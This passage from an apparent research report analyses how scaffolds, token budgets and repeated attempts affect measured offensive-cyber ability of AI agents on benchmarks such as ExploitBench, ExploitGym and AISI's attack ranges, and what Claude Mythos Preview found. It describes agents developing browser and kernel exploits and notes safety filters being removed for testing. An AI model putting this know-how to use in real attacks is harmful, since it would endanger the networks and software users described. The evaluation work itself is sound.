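On this measure, Claude Code is slightly ahead. The extra structure in the other agents made their success more consistent but didn't let them solve any new tasks. The comparison can't separate the effect of Claude Code from that of Opus 4.5, because Bouchari and colleagues changed both at once. They did isolate the effect of the model in their simplest agent, which solved 9 tasks with the older GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5.

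### When a scaffold refuses the task

A scaffold can also stop a model from attempting a task. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens after an attacker has broken into a computer. The agent starts with limited access and has to keep it after the machine restarts or the original password stops working. It gets three attempts at each of 203 tasks. Automatic checks also reject a success if the agent damaged the computer's legitimate services.

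Five models ran in a plain scaffold built with AISI's testing software, and three of them also ran in a developer's own scaffold. One of the three was GLM-5.2, which AISI found to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at the time of its tests. GLM-5.2 solved 31.5% of the tasks in the plain scaffold and 32.5% in Claude Code, a difference of two tasks.

In the other two comparisons, the safety policies of Codex CLI and Claude Code blocked all three attempts at some tasks, and Chen and colleagues excluded those tasks from the reported success rates. This removed 22 tasks for Codex CLI with GPT-5.6 Sol and 6 for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5. The last column shows the result if we count the excluded tasks as failures.

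| Model | Plain scaffold | Developer's scaffold, as reported | Developer's scaffold, with blocked tasks as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 31.5% (64 of 203) | 32.5% (66 of 203) | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.4% (86 of 203) | 44.8% (81 of 181) | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.4% (82 of 203) | 43.7% (86 of 197) | 42.4% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI is 2.4 points better than the plain scaffold if we leave out the blocked tasks and 2.5 points worse if we count them as failures. Counting them as failures makes sense for estimating what an ordinary user could achieve with Codex CLI. It makes less sense for measuring the model's skill, because the model couldn't properly attempt those tasks. A fair test of skill would compare both scaffolds on the 181 tasks that weren't blocked. The plain scaffold's success rate on those could be between 35.4% and 47.5%, depending on how many of the blocked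 tasks it solved, so the totals don't show which scaffold was better.

A scaffold can also make a larger difference early in an attempt than in the final score. Sonnet 5 produced correctly written files and scripts, the first of six stages, in about 126 tasks with the plain scaffold and 155 with Claude Code, but complete successes rose only from 82 to 86. Claude Code seems to have fixed many early mistakes on tasks that the model then failed at a later stage.

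### ExploitBench: one scaffold for every model

ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley, tries to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. The agent receives the vulnerable source code, a description of the flaw and the official fix, and must develop an exploit with V8's normal defences on. In the main comparison, nine models use the same scaffold, prompt and six tools. Each has 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning followed by one tool call. Each model makes three attempts per flaw and gets credit for anything it achieves in any of them.

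The benchmark scores 16 capabilities in five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, gaining some control over memory inside V8's sandbox (a barrier that protects the rest of the program), getting past the sandbox, and running code of the agent's choice. Automatic checks test each capability using values that change from test to test, so an agent can't succeed by reusing a value that worked once. Lee and Brumley counted 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, and none received credit for it.

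A second version of the scaffold adds "nudges", which are automatic messages during the run. They prompt the model to submit something after 50 turns without a submission, to consolidate its work after three quarters of the turns, and to continue if it stops early. No person intervenes during the run, although The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes the nudges as "occasional human hints". A third version, used only for GPT-5.5, replaces the common scaffold with Codex CLI.

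The table shows how many of the 41 flaws took each configuration to a given tier.

| Configuration | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Access beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| Mythos Preview, nudged | 38 | 37 | 27 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, nudged | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
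| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, nudged | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, nudged | 27 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

The results for Mythos Preview are strong evidence about the model, because the scaffold all the models shared did not summarise old messages or guide it. Mythos Preview did have a debugger, the official fix and an oracle it could consult at any time, but so did the other models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, reports that Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified the results.

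That post gives a higher figure for Mythos Preview, 21 of 41, because it combines the runs with and without nudges. If these are the same runs as in the table, Mythos Preview exploited 13 flaws in both versions, 5 only without nudges and 3 only with them. Nudges may not have caused these differences, because Mythos Preview typically succeeded in only two of three attempts at the flaws it exploited without nudges, so an identical rerun could also lose a few flaws and gain others. The post also says that one other model scored 2 of 41 on the benchmark's public leaderboard, and only in a proprietary scaffold. The Decoder identifies that model as GPT-5.5, which had just one complete exploit in the May preprint, using Codex CLI.

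Lee and Brumley call the benefit of Codex CLI "real but small", which is fair if only complete exploits count. GPT-5.5 had already come close on that flaw in the common scaffold, and Codex CLI let it complete the exploit. In the middle tiers, though, the scaffold mattered a great deal for GPT-5.5. Codex CLI raised the number of flaws on which the model gained control inside the sandbox from 13 to 20, and nudges raised it to 22. Codex CLI also cost about a fifth as much per run as the common scaffold.

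Gemini 3.1 Pro's losses with nudges are harder to interpret. The number of runs cut short by errors in the connection to the model roughly tripled, so some of the losses may have been technical failures rather than a reaction to the nudges. Even so, the nudged results are a reason to doubt Lee and Brumley's claim that any differences in the main comparison come from the model alone, since a common scaffold can suit some models better than others.

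### ExploitGym: each developer's own scaffold

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, instead ran each model in a recommended scaffold, usually the one from its own developer. The benchmark is also much larger, with 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It has two hours to turn this into an exploit. In the main test, the standard defences are switched off.

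To succeed, the agent has to recover a secret string that it can reach only by running code without permission. Another AI agent then judges whether the first agent used the intended flaw, since the same program may contain an easier one. The number of successful attacks is often much larger than the number that used the intended flaw.

| Model | Scaffold | Solved with the intended flaw | Solved with any flaw |
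|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Code | 157 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 120 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 54 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 15 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 12 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 7 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 4 | 11 |

The benchmark wasn't designed to compare models within a scaffold, but some of the models tested shared one. Four ran in the same version of Claude Code and solved between 4 and 157 tasks. Two others ran in Codex CLI and solved 54 and 120. The scaffold alone therefore can't explain why Mythos Preview solved ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6.

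However, these configurations differed slightly. Mythos Preview received an additional file of instructions, although Anthropic's post says that all models had identical prompts. Without a second run that leaves the file out, we can't tell how much it helped. The judging also differed. For most models, two AI judges reviewed each success and people settled any disagreements, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had only one judge, an agent built from Claude Code and Opus 4.6. In a check against human reviewers, there were 28 exploits that had used another flaw, and this judge wrongly accepted 2 of them. At that rate, it would have wrongly credited Mythos Preview with about five of its 157 successes, far too few to close the gap with Opus 4.6.

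Opus 4.7's low score is a better example of how a scaffold might matter. It is newer than Opus 4.6 but solved half as many tasks, and it often stopped early after deciding that the flaw was impossible to exploit. Its average run lasted 14 minutes, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Messages asking it to continue might have helped, but with such messages in ExploitBench, it triggered three more flaws and gained control inside the sandbox on no more flaws than before. Stopping early may therefore not have been its main problem.

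Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is much smaller in ExploitGym, at 157 to 120, than in ExploitBench. The defences are a better explanation for this than GPT-5.5's move from ExploitBench's common scaffold to Codex CLI. When Wang and colleagues switched on standard defences and repeated the tasks that each model had solved, Mythos Preview's successes on V8 fell from 38 to 17 and GPT-5.5's fell from 27 to 3, even though GPT-5.5 was still in Codex CLI. ExploitBench keeps V8's defences on throughout, and GPT-5.5 remained far behind there even in its own scaffold.

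ExploitGym also provides no specialised tools for analysing or exploiting flaws, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such tools or better instructions could improve the results. The main test used special access that removed the companies' usual safety filters. With OpenAI's default filters and ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 achieved nothing. The filters blocked 88.2% of its attempts before it used any tools, and the rest never got beyond reconnaissance. A score of 120 is therefore a poor guide to what someone with an ordinary account could have done with GPT-5.5 at the time.

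### Do stronger models need less scaffold?

The claim that stronger models need less scaffold can mean either that they match weaker models' results with a simpler scaffold or that they gain less from a better scaffold.

There is good evidence for the first. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview completed 18 exploits in the common scaffold without nudges, while GPT-5.5 completed one with Codex CLI. GPT-5 solved ten more web tasks than GPT-4.1 in the same simple agent. Incalmo is further evidence, since small models using it carried out attacks that larger models could not carry out without it.

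The second meaning is much harder to test, because a strong model often has little room to improve. In ExploitBench, nudges helped GPT-5.5 gain control inside the sandbox on nine more flaws and Mythos Preview on two more. GPT-5.5 had 28 flaws left to gain at that tier and Mythos Preview had six, so each gained about a third of what was left. At the next tier, where both had plenty of room, nudges helped Mythos Preview succeed on six more flaws, while GPT-5.5 succeeded on one fewer. These counts are small, but they give little reason to think that the stronger model benefits less.

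The weakest models in ExploitBench did not gain the most either. Even with nudges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M2.7 still gained no control inside the sandbox on any flaw. A reminder to keep working probably doesn't help a model that lacks the skill for the next step. Nudges may help most when a model is just short of succeeding. If so, the tier of models that benefits most would change as models improve.

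The other experiments can't decide the question:

- ExploitGym ran each model in only one scaffold, so it contains no measurement of what any model would gain from another.
- Bouchari and colleagues report the planner and evaluator only with GPT-5. GPT-4.1 might have gained more from them, or it might have written bad plans.
- CyberPersistBench compared complete scaffolds with each other. Sonnet 5 gained slightly more from Claude Code than GLM-5.2 did, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts, but the differences amount to a few tasks.
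- The Cybench comparison used a single model. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues deliberately chose one of middling ability, because a leading model would have solved most of the easier tasks in every scaffold. Including such a model could have made scaffolds look less important for strong models simply because the tasks were too easy.

The effect may also differ between parts of a scaffold. In the NYU CTF Bench comparison, installed security tools helped, while extra prompts and tips often made results worse. A tip may give a capable model no new information, but the model still needs a debugger to inspect a running program.

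## How much does the result depend on tokens, time and attempts?

No model AISI tested completed its range "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and a token budget limits how many an agent may read and write in one attempt. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview would have failed all ten of its attempts, and readers would probably have concluded that the model couldn't carry out the attack. AISI's July 2026 post *More compute, more capability* uses the range as an example of how a test can end before a model has shown what it can do.

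An agent may fail because it runs out of tokens while still making progress, or because it is stuck and more tokens wouldn't help. How the run ended can help show which happened. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and up to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. When the agents were told after each answer whether it was right, 39% of the failed runs on TerminalBench ended because the tokens ran out, compared with only about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. In the other failed SWE-Bench Pro runs, the model had started to repeat itself.

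These totals count everything the model reads, including the record of earlier steps, which the scaffold resends at every turn. An agent with a 100,000-token record therefore reads 10 million tokens over its next 100 turns.

Budget is a separate factor from the scaffold because an operator can raise a token limit by changing a setting and paying more, while designing a good planner takes expertise. But the scaffold can limit how much of the budget an agent uses. AISI's long runs relied on compacting older steps, and an agent that can't do this may fill its context window and stop with most of its budget unused.

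### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

The company network in "The Last Ones" has about 20 computers in four sections, according to The Decoder. The agent starts without any passwords and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and a run that fails still gets credit for the steps it completed. AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which operates physical machinery. Neither range has active defenders.

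*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports results for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and AISI later tested newer models. The table combines both sets of results for "The Last Ones".

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Runs that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
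| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 100 million | about 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |

Each tenfold increase in the token budget adds about the same number of steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and, according to the paper, required no particular technical skill from the operator. Opus 4.6 gained about six steps, close to the 59% maximum.

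However, a larger token budget can't easily make up for a weaker model. If Opus 4.6 kept gaining six steps with every tenfold increase in tokens, it would need roughly 50 billion to average all 32 steps. Mythos Preview sometimes completed all 32 within 100 million. The pattern may well not hold over such a large range, so the 50 billion figure is only illustrative.

The completion rates are rough because each comes from only ten runs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two completions for GPT-5.5, and AISI later reported three. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as 3 versus 6 completions would appear about a quarter of the time.

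AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the "Cooling Tower" range in 3 of 10 attempts, which is further evidence that it is better than the first version. The first version couldn't complete the range, and the best models up to February 2026 averaged at most 1.4 of its seven steps. The first version got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

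AISI has published two estimates of how long a human expert would need for the same 32 steps of "The Last Ones". The original paper gives 14 hours, but AISI has used 20 hours in its posts since April 2026 without explaining the change. The later figure is the better one to quote, though such a large revision suggests that neither is precise.

The choice between them doesn't affect any score, because AISI counts steps, but it matters when someone converts steps into hours. The best run in the original paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), which AISI estimated would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours (43%). The last ten steps therefore take longer on average, so a step count can make an agent look closer to finishing than it is.

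### What extra tokens buy

Inference scaling means improving results by using more computing power while a model works, rather than during training. Until late 2025 it did little for hacking agents, which tended to lose track of their progress or fail to recover from mistakes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which it helped more, run by AISI with Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' security skills. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of all the tasks AISI ran could be solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the higher limits than older models did.

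Individual runs were cheap, but repeating them makes an evaluation expensive. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular's average cost was under $1 for its easier tasks, up to $20 for most hard ones and close to $100 for a few. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 for a single model, while an attacker with one target may need only one success.

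AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, it suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular therefore recommends tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is very high when budgets are too small for any attempt to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong.

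McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, looked at where more tokens stop improving results on seven benchmarks. They ran six models on five benchmarks outside security and reused AISI's earlier data for 71 CTF tasks and "The Last Ones". On the CTF tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of five were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one.

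Other subjects gave very different results:

- On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average.
- On HealthBench, which grades medical answers, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points.
- On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million also added 0.3 points.

AISI's July post reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This is compatible with the SWE-Bench Pro figure because McFadyen and colleagues started from budgets that were already large.

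The gains in hacking may be large because an agent can usually check its own work by running an exploit and looking at the result. The cyber data can't confirm this, because AISI always told the agents whether they had succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, letting models submit further answers added 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when they weren't. The cyber curves may therefore overstate what an attacker would gain from more tokens on a task where success is hard to recognise.

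*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also finds that how much extra spending helps depends on the task. It improved results on Cybench, though unevenly. On BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive security work, it brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some of its rivals.

Runs can also take many hours. In December 2026 AISI published results for "Zero Energy", a range with stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives "just over five hours" for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is probably the time of a single run.

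Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A tester who stopped the runs after 12 hours would have recorded at least half of each Astra model's successes as failures. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

### Time horizons and the 2.5-million-token cap

AISI also expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability. AISI's May post uses 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is 16 minutes, which means AISI expects it to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble AISI's own and the model has 2.5 million tokens for each.

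To calculate a horizon, AISI assigns a human completion time to every task in its suite. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to human completion time. The horizon is the completion time at which the curve crosses 80%.

The cap on tokens shortens the horizon because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI calculates that a task of one minute for a person costs an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task costs millions, and a week-long task costs billions. A cap of 2.5 million therefore cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first, while short tasks still get a full attempt. When AISI raised the cap to 50 million, one recent model's horizon went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best current models, the estimate went from roughly 2 hours to 14. (This has nothing to do with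 the 14-hour estimate for "The Last Ones".)

AISI keeps the low cap so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because its tasks have become too easy. In May, the longest task in the suite took a human 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the cap. AISI said that without the cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate horizons. If AISI had not added longer tasks by July, the 14-hour estimate depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the length of any task it ran, so that estimate deserves less confidence than the 2-hour one.

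The measured speed of progress also depends on the token cap, so no single rate holds for every budget. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the capped horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. For models released in the year before the July post, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a horizon that doubled every five months under the lower cap would double about every three months under the higher one.

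Rising token use doesn't show that newer models are better only because they use more computing power. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that models may be using more tokens for the same work, or they may be taking on larger tasks, which would also have cost more to give to a human.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more of AISI's CTF tasks, solved them more reliably, and used fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* similarly reports that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming equal prices per token.

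### The chance of at least one success

Testers often give an agent several attempts at a task and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They could simply make k attempts and see whether any of them works. They get a steadier estimate by making a larger number of attempts, n, and calculating how often a random selection of k would include a success. If c of the n attempts succeed, the estimate is

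$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of selections without a success. For a whole benchmark, testers average the result over all the tasks.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, note that OpenAI calculated pass@12 for its o3 and o4-mini models from 16 attempts. Suppose that 2 of 16 attempts at a task succeed. There are 1,820 ways to choose 12 attempts from 16, and 91 ways to choose 12 from the 14 failures:

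$$\text{pass@}12 = 1 - \frac{\binom{14}{12}}{\binom{16}{12}} = 1 - \frac{91}{1820} = 0.95$$

So a model that fails seven attempts out of eight gets a score of 95%. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only the 95% could easily think the model is reliable.

The 95% is also very uncertain. Two successes in 16 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 38% for the true success rate, so the chance of at least one success in 12 independent attempts could be anywhere from 17% to more than 99%. Averaging over many tasks reduces this uncertainty, but that isn't possible for a claim about one particular exploit.

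Pass@k also doesn't account for how many tokens each attempt uses. An operator with 50 million tokens could make one long attempt or 25 attempts of 2 million each. In AISI's illustration, the long attempt would succeed 30% of the time and each short one 5% of the time. If every task had the same 5% chance, 25 short attempts would produce at least one success 72% of the time and would be the better choice. But an average of 5% could also mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others in so few tokens, in which case repeating the short attempts would solve no additional tasks.

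McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that shared the same total budget, on tasks outside security. On TerminalBench, the average success rate was 65.7% with the long attempt and 72.0% with the short ones. The short attempts were better only when the total budget was somewhere above 5 million tokens, presumably because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench when the budget was split. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which covers budgets up to 100 million tokens, also finds that the returns on one long run decline until it is better to spend the tokens on separate attempts.

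### When can an attacker try again?

Wei and colleagues distinguish between stateful and non-stateful targets. A target is non-stateful if it can return to its starting condition or if the attacker has identical copies of it. A downloaded program is an example, because a failed attempt on the attacker's own computer has no lasting effect and the program's owner never learns about it. Pass@k is a reasonable measure for such targets. For instance, ExploitBench's three attempts at each flaw in V8 are realistic because anybody can run V8 privately.

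A stateful target keeps the effects of earlier attempts. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a website may block an address after a suspicious request. Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt against such targets, so the right measure is pass@1, the chance of succeeding in a single attempt. The first version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@3 (the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds) of 71%. AISI could reset its range after each failure, but an intruder usually couldn't reset a real company's network, so the 30% is more relevant to real attacks.

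Many real attacks combine the two. An attacker can develop an exploit on a private copy, with as many attempts as the budget allows, and then use it once on the real system. An attacker who doesn't care which company falls victim can also get a hundred chances by making one attempt at each of a hundred companies.

Repeated attempts also help only if there is a way to tell which ones succeeded. Wei and colleagues argue that security tasks inherently have perfect checks, such as whether the attacker has gained new access. This fairly describes capturing a flag or breaking into a server, but it is much less true of searching source code for unknown flaws, where every additional attempt can produce more false alarms for somebody to examine.

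### Spending the budget on a better agent

An attacker can also spend computing power on improving the agent. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, studied an adversary with eight hours on an H100, a powerful graphics processor used for AI, which cost less than $36 to rent. The adversary had no help from a stronger model or a human expert. The agent ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a freely available model, in an existing scaffold for CTF tasks. The adversary could use five methods:

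- Make more attempts at each task.
- Allow more rounds of interaction within each attempt.
- After each failure, have the model read the record of the attempt and add advice to its own prompt for the next one.
- Train the model further on its own successful attempts.
- Have the model redesign the scaffold's workflow, test each new version on practice tasks and keep the best.

The first three use computing power during the attack. The last two use it beforehand, so they suit stateful targets, where the attacker gets only one attempt.

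The main comparison used 36 test tasks from InterCode-CTF, which come from a high-school contest. The original agent solved 58% of them, or about 21 tasks, with a single attempt at each. Rewriting the prompt after each failure worked best, ahead of simply repeating the attempt. Within the budget, it raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%, or about 29 tasks.

The other methods had clearer limits. With more rounds, the agent often got stuck repeating the same command. Further training on just 33 successful attempts improved results on new tasks, but longer training made the model's attempts more alike, so repeated attempts helped less. Redesigning the workflow produced better versions, but their scores varied a lot. Further training and workflow redesign both used much more computing power, so under a small budget most of the risk came from targets that allow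 repeated attempts.

The 40% probably overstates how much better the agent itself became. The original score is based on one attempt per task, while the improved score counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so part of the gain comes from repetition alone. Wei and colleagues also chose each method's best result on the test tasks themselves, which tends to favour lucky results. Palisade scored 95% with a simple agent, which suggests that the tasks were also fairly easy.

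Still, the study is good evidence that a single score at a fixed budget can underestimate what a determined attacker would achieve for a few dollars. The methods require very different levels of skill. Someone with no security training could repeat attempts or ask a model to revise its own prompt, but training a model on its own successes takes some knowledge of machine learning.

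## What did Claude Mythos Preview find that smaller models could not?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for a general release. Within two days AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and repairing software flaws, published tests in which much cheaper models recognised some of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. The argument that followed is the best public test of how much credit belongs to the model and how much to the system around it.

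Other models have since recognised both of the flaws at the centre of the dispute, usually after someone had selected the relevant code for them. Mythos Preview's clearest advantage is in developing exploits. In one of Anthropic's tests, it produced 181 working exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced two.

### How Anthropic searched

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, call their scaffold simple. It has six steps:

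1. The team puts the program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet access.
2. Claude ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes data from the internet might get a 5.
3. The team starts Claude Code with Mythos Preview, beginning with the highest-ranked files. Each agent gets a different file and a one-paragraph request that amounts to "please find a security vulnerability".
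4. The agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess. It reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with a demonstration.
5. Another Mythos Preview agent reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and important.
6. Professional reviewers check the most severe findings before Anthropic tells the people who maintain the software.

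Most of the published flaws are memory errors, which the team could check with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program misuses memory. This makes false reports easy to reject. Earlier in the year, the team sent Mozilla 112 reports of Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 found with this kind of check, and all 112 were real. There is no comparable check for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person without crashing.

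Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview found almost all the flaws without human help after the first prompt. This is a fair description of the runs, but people designed the procedure, chose the software and decided to concentrate on memory errors. People also helped with some of the most impressive attacks. For example, after Mythos Preview built exploits for several web browsers on its own, staff worked with it to make them more severe.

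When Anthropic published the results, it claimed thousands of high-severity and critical flaws, but its human reviewers had examined only 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of these. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports on a smaller set of 27 findings, in which 14 severity ratings were wrong, 13 of them too high.

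The two flaws that caused most of the argument are in FreeBSD and OpenBSD, operating systems that often run on servers and network equipment. The OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic found it during about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. The thousand runs don't give a success rate because the agents were working on different files, and Carlini and colleagues don't report how many looked at the right one.

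The FreeBSD flaw was 17 years old and gave an attacker complete control of a server without a password. The team also asked for exploits here, and Mythos Preview produced a working one after several hours. FreeBSD's public notice credited Nicholas Carlini "using Claude", without naming the model. *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a sceptical account from flyingpenguin, reports that Carlini confirmed by email that he had used Mythos Preview.

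Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit. The model did write several exploits that gave an ordinary user of a Linux machine full control of the machine.

### The same test with an older model

Anthropic's list of discoveries has no baseline for comparison, but its Firefox test does. Each model had five attempts at each of 50 flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, or 250 attempts in total. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits, while Mythos Preview produced 181 (72.4% of attempts) and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

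This swap isolates the effect of the model, and the gap between 2 and 181 is far too large to be noise. The older model, Opus 4.6, had found the flaws used in the test but evidently could almost never exploit them.

Both models started from known flaws, so the swap doesn't measure their ability to find new ones. The test also left out the sandbox and other defences that would normally contain an attack, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview could take over a real browser 72% of the time.

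A second Anthropic test comes closer to measuring discovery. Anthropic runs each model once at each of roughly 7,000 places where programs from about a thousand open-source projects accept input, and grades the worst crash from each run on five tiers. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 each caused around 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two tiers and one in the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the lowest two tiers, a little over twice as many, and a handful in the next two. It was also the only one of the three to reach the top tier, where the attacker controls what the program does next, and it did so ten times.

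A person can sometimes make up for a weaker model's limitations. Carlini and colleagues mention that an outside firm got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same FreeBSD flaw, although the model needed human guidance.

### Eight cheaper models and one function

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, tested the other half of the claim. He showed eight cheap models the function (a named block of code that does one job) that contained the FreeBSD flaw. He told them that the function handled data from the network and that the sender controlled the length of one field. Each model got one question and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a rough measure of its size. One of the eight, DeepSeek R1, is much larger, with 671 billion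 parameters in total.

The OpenBSD flaw was much harder because the model had to work out how several conditions interact when a number grows too large. Fort hinted at this in the prompt by asking the models to consider that behaviour. Even so, only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw, and Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B described the code as safe.

After publication, a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Fort then tested the models on the repaired version, running most of them three times. The table combines his results and uses his own grades for the OpenBSD answers.

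| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Wrongly flagged the repaired version | OpenBSD grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 0 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 3 of 3 | A- |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 1 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 3 of 3 | B- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | – | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 3 of 3 | C |
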